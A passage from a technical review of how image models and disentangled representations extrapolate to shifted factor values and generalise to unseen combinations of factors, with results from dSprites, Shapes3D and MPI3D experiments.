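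This supports the levelling-off assumption for some networks, but it can't explain the benchmark results in general. ResNet-50 uses batch normalisation, which rescales by fixed amounts at test time, so it gives no such bound. One also can't infer a network's behaviour from the shape of its units. A GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, levels off on one side and approaches a sloping straight line on the other, but Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, found that a network of GELUs diverged on both sides.

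### Drift towards a constant

The most relevant evidence for inputs with many dimensions, such as images, comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, in which Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found that predictions tend to approach the best constant guess as inputs become less like the training data. This guess is the single answer that would minimise the training loss if given for every input. Under squared error, it is the mean of the training labels.

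Kang and colleagues tested convolutional networks and transformers on eight datasets of images and text, using three loss functions. To measure the shift, they trained a separate classifier to tell test data from training data. The more easily this classifier told them apart, the closer the tested models' predictions generally were to the best constant.

They also proposed a mechanism in which the later layers of a trained network respond mainly to a few patterns of activity that are common in training. Unfamiliar inputs match these patterns less well, so their signal weakens from layer to layer. The output then comes mostly from the network's bias terms, which do not depend on the input and add up to something close to the best constant prediction. On handwritten digits and small photographs, the results were similar with batch normalisation, layer normalisation or neither.

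Images altered to fool a classifier were an exception, and gave stronger signals rather than weaker ones. Another exception was a network that estimated age from photographs of faces. Its predictions drifted towards the constant when the images were blurred, but it predicted higher ages when they had speckled noise. Kang and colleagues suggest that it had learned to treat uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles. If so, the unfamiliar noise biased the reading of a different property, age, upwards because it looked like wrinkles.

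The network still distinguishes a heart on the left from a heart on the right when its outputs level off at the edge of the training range, but it gives the same position for both once its outputs have drifted to the best constant. Drift to a constant therefore predicts that a large enough shift in size will make position unreadable too.

A small calculation shows why readings of the shifted factor would become less accurate first. It assumes that every output keeps a fraction λ of its distance from the training mean. The shifted factor has the same ranges as in the earlier example, with training values from 0 to 0.78 and test values from 0.78 to 1, and the shrinkage applies to the clamped reading of 0.78. For the unshifted factor, the calculation assumes that training covers the whole range, so R² is 1 − (1 − λ)².

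| Share kept, λ | R², shifted factor | R², unshifted factor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (pure clamping) | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | −0.16 | 0.75 |
| 0 (best constant guess) | −2.05 | 0 |

A drift of 10 per cent has no noticeable effect on the unshifted factor's score, and even a drift of 50 per cent leaves the score fairly high. High scores on unshifted factors therefore do not rule out drift.

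One result from Schott and colleagues may be a sign of such a drift. On dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, they report correlations of −0.48 or lower between the models' predictions for the shifted factor and the true values. Taken at face value, these correlations mean that the outputs fell as the true value rose, which would happen under drift but not under clamping. But if they correlated the errors, rather than the predictions, with the true values, clamping alone would make the correlation negative.

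### Has anyone measured the breakdown?

Several studies have measured how well an unshifted factor can be read when another leaves its training range, and the clearest case comes from eye tracking. *Assessment of Shift-Invariant CNN Gaze Mappings for PS-OG Eye Movement Sensors* (2019) tested networks that estimate gaze direction when the sensor has slipped further than it did in training. The gaze error grew by about 0.3 degrees when the slip was up to 0.5 mm beyond the training range, and by about 2.4 degrees when the total slip was over 2 mm. Gaze, the unshifted factor, therefore failed gradually as the slip grew. However, the study covers only gaze, so its error can't be compared with the error in reading the slip.

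Kong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Extrapolation*, tested on synthetic data whether a classifier could tell two classes apart when a separate variable moved far outside its training range. When this variable affected every input, an ordinary classifier scored 0.59, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.45 at four increasing distances, where guessing would give 0.5. Each score comes from 50 test samples and has a standard error of about 0.07, so the apparent decline could be chance. The classifier was already close to guessing at the smallest distance tested, so the results confirm that classification of an unshifted property can fail completely, but they don't show where the failure begins.

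Kang and colleagues also rotated handwritten digits, and the networks' predictions of the digit moved towards the best constant prediction as the angle increased. One can treat the digit as the unshifted factor and rotation as the shifted one, but these networks had trained only on upright digits, so they had no chance to learn that rotating a digit does not change which digit it is. In the factor benchmarks, by contrast, training varies the shifted factor over part of its range.

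People show a mild version of the effect. In *The human visual system and CNNs can both support robust online translation* (2020), participants learned new objects at one place in their field of view and then had to recognise them elsewhere. They did so reliably, though in most conditions their accuracy dropped at the largest displacement, 9 degrees.

The decisive test would be to plot the errors of both the shifted and the unshifted factors against the size of the shift, but no one seems to have published such a plot for dSprites, Shapes3D or MPI3D. These datasets do not extend far enough beyond the training range, so the test would require rendering new images.

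### When the other factors fail too

The constancy argument can fail even without a large shift, for example when two factors jointly determine the same pixels. Kong and colleagues compared two extremes theoretically. If the shifted factor affects few pixels, and the rest are enough to identify the unshifted property, one can in principle recover that property however large the shift. A cow, for instance, is still recognisable with the moon as its background.

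If the shifted factor can alter every pixel, as a camera angle does, Kong and colleagues guarantee recovery only for a property with finitely many values, such as the kind of animal, and only for shifts up to

D / (2J).

D is the smallest distance, at the edge of the training range, between images of the true category and images of any other. J is the fastest rate at which the image changes with the shifted factor. If D is 20 and J is 4, the limit on the shift is 2.5. A shift of that size moves the image by at most 10, which is half of D, so the image is still nearest to its own category. This version of the theorem gives no guarantee for a continuous factor such as position.

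Both guarantees apply to a special procedure that uses the test image while fitting the model. An ordinary network may not find the untouched pixels. In the experiment where the shift affected only part of the input, Kong and colleagues' ordinary classifier scored between 0.52 and 0.56, while their method scored between 0.70 and 0.76.

Trained networks seem to separate things better when they are farther apart in the image. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks on pictures of two handwritten digits to output the sum of two hidden values, one for each digit. When the digits were closer together, the networks' internal representations encoded more about the particular pair, and predictions for new pairs shrank more towards the mean. Layout may also explain why Shapes3D was the easiest of the benchmark datasets. Schott and colleagues point out that its floor, walls and object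 are mostly in the same places in every image, so a network can read a colour from a fixed spot. In MPI3D, the network first has to find the robot arm.

A factor that changes where others appear in the picture causes a different problem. Suppose an object's height in the picture is v = p + kh, where p is the object's own position, h is the height of the camera, and k is how far the picture moves per unit of camera height. As the camera rises, v changes but p does not, so the network has to compute p as v − kh. If it clamps h at the highest training value, its estimate of p will be off by k times the error in h. This would explain the camera-height exception in MPI3D.

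Similarly, the left edge of the bar equals the centre minus half of (length − 1), so k is one half, and a length error of two pixels produces an edge error of one pixel. Rocha and colleagues state a general rule of this kind: an output inherits the limits of every fitted component used to compute it, and of no others. Position should therefore still be readable at a new size if the network computes it without using size.

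Correlation in the training data can make a network use size even when it has no need to. Suppose size and position both have variance 1 and correlation ρ, and the image gives only a blurred indication of position, with error variance τ². The best linear estimate of position is

w × (indicated position) + (1 − w)ρ × (size), with w = (1 − ρ²)/(1 − ρ² + τ²).

With ρ = 0.8 and τ = 0.6, w is one half, and the position estimate moves by 0.4 for each unit of size. It does not move if ρ is 0, as in the extrapolation split, or if the image shows position perfectly. Correlation should therefore do the most harm to factors that are hard to see.

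Networks may take the shortcut even when the image contains all the information they need. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained convolutional networks, residual networks and vision transformers on a task in which a context cue determined which of two objects mattered. They left some combinations out of the training data, so the cue alone predicted the right answer for two thirds of it. The networks did worse than chance on the missing combinations. Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their condition on training directions. If camels appear only in deserts, for example, some combinations of features are missing, and a network may extrapolate wrongly even when the target function is linear.

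Several factors can also leave their training ranges at once. The averaging model shows what can happen in that case when the training bars are centred no further right than pixel 10, on a line that starts at pixel 1.

| Test bar | Predicted length | Predicted centre |
|---|---|---|
| Length 5, centre 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Length 5, centre 10 | 3 | 9.5 |
| Length 3, centre 12 | 1.2 | 5.9 |
| Length 5, centre 12 | 2 | 10 |

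In the first row only the length is new, and the centre is predicted correctly. In the second row the centre appeared in training but is at the edge of its range. No training bar lies further to the right to balance the ones on the left, so the predicted centre is off by half a pixel. In the last row both factors are new, and the predicted length drops from 3 to 2.

The third row has a familiar length and a new position, and both predictions are poor. The test bar barely overlaps any training bar, so all ten single-pixel bars and one longer bar are equally near to it. Their average position is close to the middle of the training positions, much like the drift to a constant. Sethi and colleagues' image generators showed the same asymmetry, since a new size left position intact but a new position distorted size. A convolutional network should lose less accuracy here than the averaging model,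 because it can respond to a bar's length wherever the bar is.

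## What happens when every value is familiar but the combination is new?

Montero and colleagues ran two composition tests on dSprites, an easier one called recombination-to-element and a harder one called recombination-to-range. In the harder test, they withheld every image with a square on the right. Variational autoencoders had to reconstruct the withheld images in both of these tests and in an extrapolation test.

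| Test | Missing from dSprites training | Typical result |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | one combination of all five factors (certain ellipses in one corner) | correct drawing |
| Recombination-to-range | every square in the right half | wrong shape, or a blob, in the right place |
| Extrapolation | every shape in the right half | a shape near the middle |

Every model passed the element test and failed the other two, on both dSprites and Shapes3D. Withholding large squares, or squares turned by more than 90 degrees, had a similar effect to withholding squares on the right. Models with entangled representations tended to fail by drawing a blurred blob in the right place, which keeps the average pixel error low, while more disentangled ones drew the most similar shape they had seen there. On Shapes3D, training left out oblong objects in half of the colours, and the models did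 better on cyan oblong objects than on magenta ones, because cyan is close to the familiar green. Montero and colleagues concluded that the models generalise by overall similarity to the training images.

Training a model to redraw images may do little to make it learn how properties combine, so the researchers also devised a composition task. The model receives two images and an instruction such as "shape", and has to draw the first image with the shape of the second. It learned this task on dSprites but still did badly on the harder tests. The losses below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better.

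| Test | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Recombination-to-element | 36.6 | 13.7 |
| Recombination-to-range | 50.1 | 346.1 |
| Extrapolation | 31.7 | 19,138.8 |

The test loss in the top row is below the training loss, presumably because the withheld ellipses were easy to draw. The large gap between the other two rows makes sense if drawing the wrong shape in the right place causes pixel errors only near its outline, while drawing a shape in the wrong place gets nearly all of its pixels wrong.

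### Encoder error and decoder error

When an autoencoder reconstructs a square as an ellipse, the error could come from the encoder or the decoder. The encoder may have given the square the code for an ellipse, which the decoder then drew correctly. Or the encoder may have produced the right code, and the decoder failed to draw the square because that combination of values was not in the training data.

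In *Lost in Latent Space*, Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) set out to separate these two errors. To do so, one has to know which code a square on the right ought to get, and that requires shape and position to have coordinates of their own. The composition task encourages this, because the model mixes the codes of the two images coordinate by coordinate:

z_out = (1 − c) · z_first + c · z_second.

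In one version, c is 1 for the coordinate assigned to the instruction and 0 for the other nine, so the model can produce the correct image only if that coordinate encodes all of the named property and nothing else. The model also had to reconstruct both input images, which made its encoder and decoder an ordinary autoencoder as well. The models that Montero and colleagues examined most closely typically had disentanglement scores above 0.95.

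The researchers withheld from training squares in the right half of the image in dSprites, blue and purple pill-shaped objects in Shapes3D, and cylinders across half the range of one arm joint in MPI3D. The reconstructions of these images usually had the right position or colour but the wrong shape. Squares became ellipses, pills became spheres and cylinders became pyramids.

The error was already present in the encoder's output. On dSprites and Shapes3D, the codes for combinations left out of training were shifted towards the codes of familiar combinations, and were much more spread out than the codes of training images. The shift was smaller on MPI3D, where it was clearest at arm angles far from the familiar ones.

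Two further experiments suggest that the encoder's failure wasn't caused by training it alongside a poor decoder. In one, the researchers trained encoders without a decoder to output the true factor values. In the other, they trained a decoder on all of dSprites, froze it, and trained a new encoder with it while withholding the squares on the right. The decoder had already learned to draw those squares, so any errors had to come from the encoder. Both kinds of encoder misplaced the missing combinations, which fits the low composition scores of the supervised networks that Schott and colleagues tested.

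Which shape a supervised encoder predicted instead of the square isn't very informative. These encoders apparently output the shape as a single number, and dSprites numbers its shapes in the order square, ellipse, heart. An output that moves from "square" towards the mean will therefore be close to "ellipse", whatever the image looks like.

The decoder can also be at fault. In 2021, Montero and colleagues also trained decoders that received the true factor values, with no encoder, and these could not draw the missing squares either. *Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) reports a similar failure on a simpler task, in which a convolutional decoder receives separate codes for horizontal and vertical position and has to draw a soft round spot there. The decoder failed on withheld combinations under several ways of coding the positions. *Learning Compositional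 Latent Structure with Vector Networks* (2026) reproduced the basic pattern on a 28 by 28 grid with a square region missing from the middle.

If the spot has appeared in three of the four cells of a two-by-two grid, both rows and both columns are familiar. But the pixel in the fourth cell has never been lit, so the decoder has no training examples from which to learn which inputs should light it.

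Some decoders can fill such a gap. Montero and colleagues tested one that gives each pixel its own coordinates, first on images of a single circle, then on images of a triangle or a square.

| Images | Withheld | Training loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| circle | circles in the middle | 115.9 | 157.8 |
| circle | circles in one corner | 114.0 | 4,313.2 |
| triangle or square | triangles in the middle | 129.8 | 267.7 |
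| triangle or square | triangles in one corner | 129.5 | 523.6 |

When trained on circles alone, the model could draw them in the middle, where its training data had circles on every side of the gap, but not in the corner. When trained on circles and squares, it failed in both places. The corner loss was still much lower than with circles alone, probably because the model had learned to draw in that corner from the squares and only had to get the shape right.

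### Factors that share pixels

All the failures on the standard datasets involve shape and another factor that affects the same part of the image. Montero and colleagues suspected that this overlap caused the failures. They call two factors interactive if they jointly determine the same pixels, and non-interactive if each determines different pixels.

The floor and wall colours of Shapes3D are non-interactive. In a simplified image of two pixels, the upper pixel shows the wall and the lower pixel shows the floor, each either dark or bright. The training set contains every combination except a bright wall with a bright floor. A network that reads the wall from the upper pixel and the floor from the lower one will read the missing image correctly without learning anything about how walls and floors combine.

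Shape and position interact. A line of six pixels can hold a solid bar or a bar with a gap, and either bar can be on the left or the right.

| Image | Pixels | In training? |
|---|---|---|
| solid bar, left | 111000 | yes |
| gapped bar, left | 101000 | yes |
| solid bar, right | 000111 | yes |
| gapped bar, right | 000101 | no |

The new image differs from the solid bar on the right in one pixel and from the gapped bar on the left in four. A model that relies on similarity will therefore report the correct position and the wrong shape, just as the autoencoders did. The gap appears at the second pixel when the bar is on the left and at the fifth when it is on the right, but in training the fifth pixel was lit whenever the bar was on the right. To report the correct shape, the model has to learn that a bar's gap moves with the bar. The convolutional layers in these encoders should help, but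 the fully connected layers that follow them have separate weights for each location.

Adding up the separate changes doesn't work either. When the bar is on the left, changing it from solid to gapped subtracts 1 from the second pixel. Doing the same subtraction on the solid bar on the right gives the second pixel a brightness of −1 and leaves the fifth pixel lit. For the wall and floor, the corresponding sum gives exactly the right image. It is also easiest to prove that composition will succeed when a generator adds up in this way.

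To test the idea, Montero and colleagues withheld combinations of factors that don't overlap. On Shapes3D they left out images that paired warm-coloured floors with cold-coloured walls. On MPI3D they left out images of cylinders and spheres against a salmon background, and fixed one arm joint so that the object couldn't cover the coloured strip. The table gives reconstruction errors for Wasserstein autoencoders, which are similar to VAEs but constrain the overall distribution of codes instead of the code of each image.

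| Missing combination | Interactive? | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites: squares on the right | yes | 2.0 | 45.1 |
| Shapes3D: pills in blue and purple | yes | 5.9 | 214.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders at half of the arm angles | yes | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| Shapes3D: warm floors with cold walls | no | 5.1 | 6.4 |
| MPI3D: cylinders and spheres on salmon | no | 1.7 | 2.5 |

The models could now reconstruct the missing combinations, and the encoder placed their codes correctly. The MPI3D result involves shape, so shape isn't a problem in every combination. The contrast is less clear than it appears in the table, because the Shapes3D rows come from models that learned the mixing weights c. With fixed weights, the error on floors and walls rose from 5.9 to 32.9, still far below the 224.2 that the same kind of model reached on pills.

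The researchers also checked whether the models failed because withholding squares from half of the image meant they saw fewer squares, but showing all shapes equally often did not help. Shape might also be hard because it takes a few unrelated values, so they tried CascadeVAE, which has discrete coordinates as well as continuous ones. It turned many of the missing squares into hearts and other shapes. This is a weak test, since CascadeVAE did not separate the factors well even on its training images. Commutative LieGroupVAE, which represents changes to a factor as learned transformations, did separate them, with scores of about 0.9. It succeeded on floors and walls but failed on pills and squares, like the other models.

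Montero and colleagues concluded that disentangled models learn to associate parts of the image with factors, but not how the factors act together to produce the image. On this view, a model's success with floors and walls is not evidence that it understands anything about composition.

### How many combinations are enough?

Later work suggests that sharing pixels is only part of the explanation. Sethi and colleagues trained their image generators on 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the combinations of two factors, with every value appearing in at least one of them. For each factor, in the order named, the table gives the percentage of images that had the correct value when the generators were tested on the combinations left out of training.

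| Pair of factors | 25% of combinations | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| position, shape | 97.6, 12.9 | 99.6, 54.6 | 100, 100 |
| position, size | 99.8, 46.3 | 100, 96.0 | 100, 99.7 |
| position, rotation | 64.9, 5.6 | 95.3, 73.8 | 100, 100 |
| size, shape | 26.2, 34.4 | 50.5, 82.5 | 72.3, 93.7 |
| colour, position | 97.4, 99.5 | 100, 100 | 100, 100 |
| colour, shape | 94.5, 93.2 | 95.6, 98.0 | 100, 100 |

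When training covers few combinations of position and shape, the generator puts an object of the wrong shape in the right place, as the autoencoders do. This looks just like partial modularity, although both factors are still within their training ranges. The error disappears when training covers 75 per cent of the combinations, so a generator can learn to combine factors that affect the same pixels.

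Colour does not fit the interaction account well. It affects the same pixels as shape and position, yet the generators combined it with either of them almost perfectly after training on a quarter of the combinations. The autoencoders, however, had failed badly on blue pills, perhaps partly because they had seen pills in so few colours. For that test, Montero and colleagues kept only every other hue of Shapes3D, and pills appeared in about half of the five that remained. In a separate experiment with a fixed number of images, Sethi and colleagues found accuracy of about 40 per cent on missing combinations when each shape had appeared in two colours on average, 59 to 100 per cent with four, and 100 per cent with six or more. The position of the gap may also matter, since the hues missing for pills were next to each other.

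Adding more images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy, but accuracy rose when Sethi and colleagues spread a fixed number of images over more combinations. One pair of factors, shape and number of objects, did not improve with coverage. At 75 per cent coverage, accuracy was only 10.0 per cent for shape and 46.4 per cent for number, mostly because the model drew objects that touched and so merged into one.

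Image generators can also get colour wrong. *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) describes a model trained without any big blue triangles. When prompted for one, it produced a big red triangle, probably the closest combination in its training data. When prompted for a small red triangle, it sometimes produced a small red circle and sometimes a big red triangle. Which factor the model gets wrong seems to depend on which training images are most similar to the requested one.

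Supervised networks behave similarly. Camposampiero and colleagues fixed the number of training images and the number of combinations, and varied only which combinations were missing. On dSprites and Shapes3D, most networks scored close to 100 per cent as long as every pair of factor values had appeared together in training. They did much worse when some pairs were missing, and shape with size was among the hardest pairs. This would explain why Montero and colleagues' models passed the element test, in which every pair still appears, and failed the range test, in which "square" and "right" never appear together.

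Giving each factor its own sub-network raised the share of MPI3D images with every factor predicted correctly from 41.6 per cent, for an ordinary 18-layer residual network, to 70.8 per cent, but it added three to six times the original number of parameters. Separating only the first layer raised the share to 54.0 per cent and added at most 16 per cent more parameters.

### Drawing one object at a time

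In *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024) tested a different kind of model, Slot Attention, on the missing pills. Its slots compete for patches of the image, and its decoder draws the contents of each slot separately before merging them. The model in this study learned from pixels alone, whereas other slot models start from the features of a large pretrained network.

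On the missing pills, the slot model had a test error of 9.76, against 180.34 for a Wasserstein autoencoder. Errors below about 20 on this dataset are usually invisible, so the slot model clearly succeeded on a test that earlier models had failed. It also had a lower training error, 1.63 against 18.66, so part of its advantage is unrelated to new combinations. From training to test, its error grew about sixfold and the autoencoder's about tenfold.

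It did less well when training omitted half of the rotations of the heart in dSprites. Its drawings seemed to have the right shape and angle, but the hearts came out deformed. The test error was 3.06, well below the 10 at which errors on dSprites usually become visible. A heart's notch covers few pixels, so getting it wrong adds little to an error summed over the whole image.

Montero and colleagues suggest that the notch causes the trouble. Neither the square nor the ellipse has one, so a notch at a new angle is a new local pattern as well as a new combination. To remove this difficulty, they made a dataset from the twelve pentominoes, shapes built from five equal squares. All twelve consist of straight edges and right-angled corners, and varying their size, rotation and position gives 960,000 images. They used a simplified model with a single slot, which separates the shape from the background.

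The first test withheld half of the rotations for four of the twelve shapes. The other eight still appeared at every angle, so edges and corners at those angles were familiar. The single-slot model redrew the missing combinations convincingly, with an error of 2.15, while the autoencoder made systematic mistakes and had an error of 10.55. Each error was about twice that model's training error, so here too the drawings are better evidence than the ratio.

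Then they withheld some shapes altogether.

| Shapes missing from training | Training error | Test error on those shapes |
|---|---|---|
| one | 1.65 | 2.47 |
| three | 1.29 | 2.63 |
| six | 1.25 | 6.37 |

When training left out up to three shapes, the model still drew them well. When it left out six, corners became less sharp, some shapes were deformed, and the model sometimes drew a V as a W. An unseen pentomino is a new value of the shape factor, but it is also a new arrangement of familiar edges and corners, so the model may have been combining these smaller parts, which the factors don't describe.

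Each of these results comes from one random seed. Montero and colleagues say that preliminary runs with several models differed little, but the small difference between one and three missing shapes could easily be due to chance.

Reading the factors from the single-slot model's representation revealed a more serious limit. A classifier identified the shape in 97.7 per cent of familiar images but only 49.9 per cent of images with new pairings of shape and rotation. For a readout of rotation, the mean squared error rose from 0.022 to 0.42. The representation evidently held enough information to redraw a shape at a new angle, but not in a form that a readout trained on familiar combinations could use. The slot results above all measure redrawing, so they don't show that the factors can still be read.

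### Handing the model its factors

Another approach builds the separation of factors into the network's operations. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz, 2026) represents an object as a table with one row for each property, or role, and each row holds the code for that property's value. The object is O = Σ r_j ⊗ f_j, where r_j is the vector for a role and f_j is the vector for its value. A sum of this kind is called a tensor-product representation (TPR).

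Their attention mechanism searches such tables. To find the shape of the yellow object among several, it first scores each object by how well its colour row matches "yellow", using the product r_colourᵀ O f_yellow. It then adds up the objects, weighted by their scores, and takes the shape row of the total. In the composition task, the right answer is the first object with one row replaced by the corresponding row of the second. The mechanism can express this replacement directly.

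Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz tested one layer of this mechanism on versions of the composition task that withheld large objects on the right, squares on the right, or red squares. Averaged over five seeds, its loss on the missing combinations was lower than that of one layer of ordinary attention or a one-layer residual network. It still did better when two factors interacted, and the researchers know of no earlier architecture that generalised this well in that case.

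Their interaction is milder than the one in images, because shape and colour keep their own clean rows and the researchers add another row that mixes the two. For shape and colour, this extra row makes part of the test impossible, because each pairing has its own random vector and no training example contains the one for a red square. A model can copy that vector if one of its inputs is already a red square, but it cannot work the vector out from a red heart and a green square. Any advantage in that case must come from the other rows. The interaction between size and position is a fairer test, since its extra row follows a fixed rule (add the two codes and rescale) that a model could learn from other combinations.

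The mechanism also takes factor values entered by hand instead of images, so it skips the step at which Montero and colleagues' encoders failed in 2022, which was to work out from the pixels that the shape on the right was a square. Civelekoğlu and Prémont-Schwarz propose adding a learned encoder next and caution that the advantage of a single layer may not hold in a network of many layers.

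## Does a more disentangled representation generalise better?

In the largest comparison, models that separated the factors better also tended to read them more accurately from shifted images, but another study with a different design found no such tendency. Separation alone does not guarantee generalisation, because a network given perfectly separated factors as input can still fail on new combinations of them.

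### Disentanglement scores and test accuracy

Schott and colleagues tested whether disentanglement correlates with generalisation in models trained with four methods: the β-VAE, Ada-GVAE, and two others that learn from related images, SlowVAE and PCL. They compared the Eastwood and Williams disentanglement score of each model's ten-number representation with the readout's R² on the test images. The Pearson correlation was 0.63, which means that a linear fit accounts for about 40 per cent of the variation in R², and the rank correlation was 0.67. The relationship varied with the dataset and the split, and for composition on Shapes3D it was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

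The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because Schott and colleagues computed the disentanglement scores from training and test images together. An encoder that misplaces the test images will probably score lower just for that, so the score partly measures generalisation itself. A score from the training images alone would be more relevant to someone choosing between models before seeing any shifted images.

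The disentanglement models also generalised worse overall than networks trained directly on labelled images, whose training did not specifically encourage them to separate the factors internally. Schott and colleagues say their findings agree with *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings* (2021), in which Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues tested extrapolation of a single factor. Schott and colleagues describe the correlation in both studies as light.

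Xu, Niethammer and Raffel (2022) came to a different conclusion in *Compositional Generalization in Unsupervised Compositional Representation Learning*. They trained β-VAEs, and a variant called the β-TCVAE that directly penalises dependence between coordinates, on a random tenth of dSprites or of the MPI3D photographs. They then fitted linear readouts with few labels, typically 500. Every test image showed a new combination of factor values, but the split was random, so this is a mild test of composition.

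On dSprites, none of four common disentanglement scores correlated positively with accuracy on the new combinations. Raising β increased the scores but lowered accuracy. Accuracy was usually highest at β = 0, which puts no pressure on the model to separate factors. The readouts also tended to do better on the layers just before or after the bottleneck than on the bottleneck itself, which is the layer these methods are supposed to disentangle.

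Lost information could also explain this result. A larger β encourages disentanglement but also narrows the bottleneck, so a more disentangled model may be less accurate because it encodes less information. Xu and colleagues report accuracy on new combinations but not how much it drops from accuracy on familiar ones, so their scores don't separate lost information from a failure to recombine. A fairer test would compare models that encode equal amounts of information about the factors and differ only in how they arrange it.

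Their best models had a different kind of bottleneck, a short message of discrete symbols. In these emergent-language autoencoders, one network describes the image in a message and another redraws the image from it. With 100 or 500 labels on dSprites, readouts that used the layer after the message beat every variant of the other two methods. Here too, models with more room for information generally did better. Ten symbols from a vocabulary of 256 can carry 80 bits, and longer messages or larger vocabularies tended to raise accuracy on MPI3D.

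The models almost always used messages of the maximum length, although seven symbols, one for each factor, would be enough to describe any MPI3D image. A standard score for languages made of such messages, which measures whether similar images get similar messages, did not correlate strongly with accuracy.

### Flaws in the scores

Some of the disagreement may come from the disentanglement scores. Mahon and colleagues point out that the common ones match each factor to the coordinate most informative about it, even if two factors then share a coordinate. In their example, a dataset contains squares and circles, each blue or yellow. The first coordinate is 0 for blue squares, 1 for yellow circles, and random for the other two kinds of image, so it predicts colour and shape with 75 per cent accuracy each. The second coordinate is noise and predicts both at the chance level of 50 per cent, so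 both factors are matched to the first.

Now suppose the second coordinate improves until it predicts shape with 70 per cent accuracy. The representation is now closer to having one coordinate for colour and another for shape. But the gap between the best and second-best coordinates for shape has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 5, so scores that reward a large gap go down. Mahon and colleagues calculate that three common scores fall in this case, including the one Schott and colleagues used.

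Scores that check one coordinate at a time can also miss information that several coordinates hold jointly. In an extreme case, the object is a square whenever two binary coordinates agree and a circle whenever they differ. Either coordinate alone may then carry no information about shape, even though the two together determine it exactly.

Mahon and colleagues assigned each factor its own coordinate, choosing the assignment that captured the most total information. Their two new scores measure how well a factor can be predicted from its coordinate alone, and how much accuracy a network loses when it has every coordinate except that one. To see which scores are useful, they tested whether classifiers could identify unseen combinations of factors, such as yellow circles after training on the other three pairings of colour and shape. Existing models generally did poorly. Most of the scores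 correlated with accuracy on this task, and the two new ones correlated most strongly. This supports Schott and colleagues' finding that disentanglement and generalisation are positively related, and suggests that better scores might make the relationship look stronger.

### Mixed coordinates that still work

A single score for a whole representation can also hide entanglement between one pair of factors. Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models, most of them on datasets in which they had correlated two factors. In one version of Shapes3D, larger objects tended to appear at larger viewing angles. The strength of the correlation depended on σ, the typical departure from a straight-line relationship as a fraction of the factor's range, so a smaller σ means a stronger correlation. The table shows how entangled the correlated pair was in models trained without labels, with higher numbers meaning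 more entanglement.

| Correlated pair | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.4 | σ = 0.7 | No correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: object size, viewing angle | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| dSprites: rotation, horizontal position | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| MPI3D: two arm joints | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

The damage was mostly limited to the correlated pair. On Shapes3D, the typical score for other pairs stayed between 0.08 and 0.09 at every correlation strength, and standard scores computed over all the factors did not show the problem.

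In the strongly correlated Shapes3D models, one coordinate typically followed the line along which size and angle rose together, and another captured departures from it. Träuble and colleagues took the most disentangled of the 180 models trained at σ = 0.2 and gave it large objects at small viewing angles, a combination with essentially zero probability in training. The model reconstructed them successfully. Lines drawn through the training codes for equal size and equal angle form a grid when extended straight, and the encoder placed the new objects at the matching positions on that grid.

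So this model handled new combinations of two factors that it had failed to disentangle. The simple example of mixed coordinates used earlier, a = (s + p)/√2 and b = (s − p)/√2 for size s and position p, shows why this is possible. Size is

s = (a + b)/√2,

and a linear readout can learn this formula from the training images. The formula stays correct for every combination of size and position, as long as the encoder goes on computing a and b in the same way. A readout doesn't need each factor to have its own coordinate. It needs the encoder's rule to keep holding on new images, which a disentanglement score from the training images cannot establish.

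It is uncertain how common this behaviour is. The detailed evidence comes from one selected model and a handful of images, though Träuble and colleagues show similar pictures for other models, including some where colour was one of the correlated factors. Size and viewing angle both change the image gradually, whereas the experiments on missing squares and pills involved shape, which has no natural order for a grid to continue. In those experiments, the encoder moved new combinations towards familiar ones.

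After training, Träuble and colleagues also used 100 labelled images, about 0.02 per cent of Shapes3D, to fit a linear regression from the two mixed coordinates to the two correlated factors. This reduced the factors' entanglement from 0.38 to 0.17. Ada-GVAE, trained on pairs of images that differed in one factor, often reached a perfect disentanglement score however strong the correlation was. The image pairs followed the same correlation, so the method did not need examples of large objects at small angles.

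### The perfect-representation test

When a disentanglement model fails on shifted images, either the encoder or the readout could be at fault. To find out which, Schott and colleagues removed the encoder and trained the readout on the true factor values. They did this for all four splits of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, once with the original values and once with their signs reversed. The lowest of the 24 test scores was an R² of 0.996.

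The readout only had to copy its inputs or reverse their signs, including for values beyond the training range. This function is easy for it to extend because ReLU networks tend to extrapolate linearly. The result shows that a readout trained on a limited range can still be right outside it if the representation gives the true factors. The disentanglement models' low scores must therefore come mainly from encoders that do not recover the true factors from shifted images. This agrees with the encoder errors that Montero and colleagues measured directly.

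Schott and colleagues chose the sign reversal because methods such as SlowVAE are guaranteed, under their assumptions, to recover the factors up to order and sign. They note that the test does not cover weaker guarantees, which also allow each factor to be stretched nonlinearly. Ada-GVAE has this weaker guarantee, and the difference matters a great deal for extrapolation.

Suppose a coordinate equals position up to 0.78, the end of the training range, and then rises only half as fast. It still depends only on position, so the representation is perfectly disentangled even on the test images. But a position of 1 gives a coordinate of 0.89, and a readout that has learned to copy the coordinate will output 0.89. The training images can't reveal this error, because the coordinate equals position in all of them. A perfectly disentangled representation can therefore lead to a wrong reading of the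 shifted factor while all the others are read correctly.

Stretching is less of a problem in a composition split, because training includes every value of every factor. A readout can therefore learn the whole of each stretched scale, and if it treats the coordinates separately, it will also be right about new combinations. But an ordinary network receives all the coordinates at once, and nothing forces it to treat them separately.

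### Exact coordinates, wrong picture

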